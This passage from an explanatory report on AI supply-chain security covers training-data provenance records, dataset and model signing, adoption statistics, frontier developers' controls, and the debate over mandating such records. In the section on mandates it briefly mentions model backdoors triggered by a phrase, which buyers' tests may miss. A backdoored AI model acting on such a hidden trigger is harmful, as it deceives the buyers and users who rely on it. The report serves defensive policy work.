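| EU training-content summary | Named large datasets, main web domains, broad amounts | Anyone | The corpus, or a record tying it to the model |
| EU technical documentation | Account of data provenance, selection and filtering | EU and national authorities | Digests and logs, if the developer kept them |
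| California's AB 2013 | High-level summary with twelve items | Anyone | The corpus, or a record tying it to the model |
| China's GB/T 45654 | Licences, contracts and collection records | The provider and its assessors | The other party's copy, and digests of the delivered files |

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which bring in someone from outside to check the developer's account. How much this helps with provenance depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its published safety plan would look at training records only if the plan had promised them. An auditor testing a claim about training data in 2028 would also need records made at the time of the training run, which for some models will be in 2026 or 2027. A developer that waits until the first audit to start hashing its data will have no hashes from those runs.

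### The 2025 guidance on securing AI data

The most specific official advice on digests and signatures is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued in May 2025. It is meant for organisations that train or run AI systems, and following it is voluntary.

The agencies recommend tracking where data came from and logging its path through the system in a signed, append-only database, which a laboratory could build as a transparency log. They also recommend using digests to detect changes to data in storage and in transit. Each original dataset should be signed, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. A reviewer could then see which employee changed a filter's output, not just that it had changed.

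The agencies ask for signatures that would resist a quantum computer, which could break most signatures in use today, including Sigstore's usual ones. This is a reasonable worry for a dataset that a laboratory may need to defend in fifteen years, though a timestamp in a quantum-resistant log would help keep older signatures trustworthy.

For web-scale datasets, the guidance adopts Carlini and colleagues' proposal to publish a digest for each listed item. The agencies don't say what a laboratory should do when most mismatches come from harmless edits.

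### How many models come with a signature?

NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and IBM signs its Granite models. Each company signs its own releases, so a single decision covers them all. The Kaggle trial mentioned earlier tests signing on a site where anybody can upload, which is harder. Hugging Face, the largest hub, has more than 2 million models. It lets users sign their changes but does not require them to.

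Few counts exist. For a 2024 paper, Schorlemmer and colleagues measured signatures in four public registries, using data from 2022 and 2023. About 95% of files were signed on Maven Central, a collection of Java packages that refuses unsigned uploads, compared with under 2% on Hugging Face. The share for models may have risen since, because the data predate the OpenSSF tool and NVIDIA's programme. Both registries had signing tools available, so the gap is probably due to Maven Central's signing requirement. However, users could not verify many of Maven Central's signatures, for instance because the public key could not be found.

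A signature is the least demanding of the records described so far. The closest thing to a count of complete provenance comes from Liu and Tsai, who found that none of 198 popular repositories of quantized models recorded enough to reproduce the published file. Bills of materials are harder to count because sellers often give them only to customers, and the G7 list of elements that could be used to judge whether an AI bill of materials is complete dates only from May 2026.

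The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers on what they disclose publicly. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed which companies and questions they included. In both years, training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

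### What frontier developers say about their own controls

Google's paper on the AI supply chain gives the fullest account by a large developer. It describes an internal approach based on SLSA and Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks whether software went through review and an approved build before letting it run on Google's machines. The paper covers provenance for models and for data in different sections, and it treats signing for use outside the company as a separate problem. That separation is sensible because an internal check protects Google against a rogue employee or an intruder, but customers can't see its results.

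Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends that AI companies require two people to approve sensitive changes and that they apply NIST's framework and SLSA to model development. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) focuses on preventing the theft of weights and describes requiring several people to approve access to them. These companies worry most about theft, and controls against copying weights don't necessarily record how the weights were made.

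All three are the companies' own descriptions, and none includes an outsider's test of the training record for a released model. Large developers hire auditors for general security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and those auditors may confirm that a company restricts access to its systems and reviews changes to its code. But they do not normally recompute the digest of a model's declared corpus or look for evidence that the training run read that corpus, so a buyer learns very little about the model from such a certificate.

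### Should governments require these records?

Opponents of mandates say that companies respond to required forms by producing paperwork. MeriTalk's *OMB Cyber Branch Chief Pushes for Smarter Cyber Spending* reports that Nick Polk, who heads OMB's cybersecurity branch, made this argument at an event in July 2026. He said that an agency can tick every box and have "a paperwork tower" as tall as the Empire State Building, but that this won't stop a determined intruder. Polk prefers to measure performance, for example by how quickly an agency notices a break-in.

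That works for an agency's own network but is harder to apply to a model bought from somebody else, because a backdoor activated by a trigger phrase causes no detectable incident until an attacker uses it. The buyer has to rely on tests, which may miss the trigger, and on the supplier's account of how it made the model.

Biden's January 2025 order responded to nearly the same complaint as Polk's, that suppliers sign attestations without doing the work. The Biden administration wanted CISA to check a sample of the attestations against evidence, while the next administration stopped requiring them. Nobody found out whether sampling would have worked. CISA would have needed staff who could judge the evidence, and there was no agreed form of evidence for AI models.

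Trade secrecy is a stronger objection for models than for ordinary software. A laboratory's mix of sources helps make its model better than a competitor's, and xAI's lawsuit is based on this argument. Contractors made a related point to GSA about documentation. A developer that names its sources also takes on the legal risk mentioned earlier, while one that says nothing usually faces no penalty. As long as buyers accept undocumented models, a laboratory that keeps careful records and publishes them bears the expense and the legal risk, and its customers can't tell whether its records are more truthful than a rival's.

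But secrecy is mainly an argument against public descriptions, which the EU summary and AB 2013 require. It is a much weaker argument against a Merkle root, which reveals practically nothing about the documents and takes little compute. A law could require a laboratory to hash its token files before a training run, deposit the signed result with a regulator, and open the data to a confidential auditor if something went wrong. This would commit the laboratory to one account of its data before any incident. The laboratory could still deposit the digest of a corpus it didn't use, so the auditor would need one of the tests for linking data to weights.

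Tracing where each document came from takes staff time, and for old datasets the information may be gone. A rule that demanded complete origins would push laboratories to claim more than they know, which is the behaviour critics of the US form complained about. Letting them answer "unknown", as CISA does for missing fields in a software bill of materials, would at least allow them to admit gaps without breaking the law.
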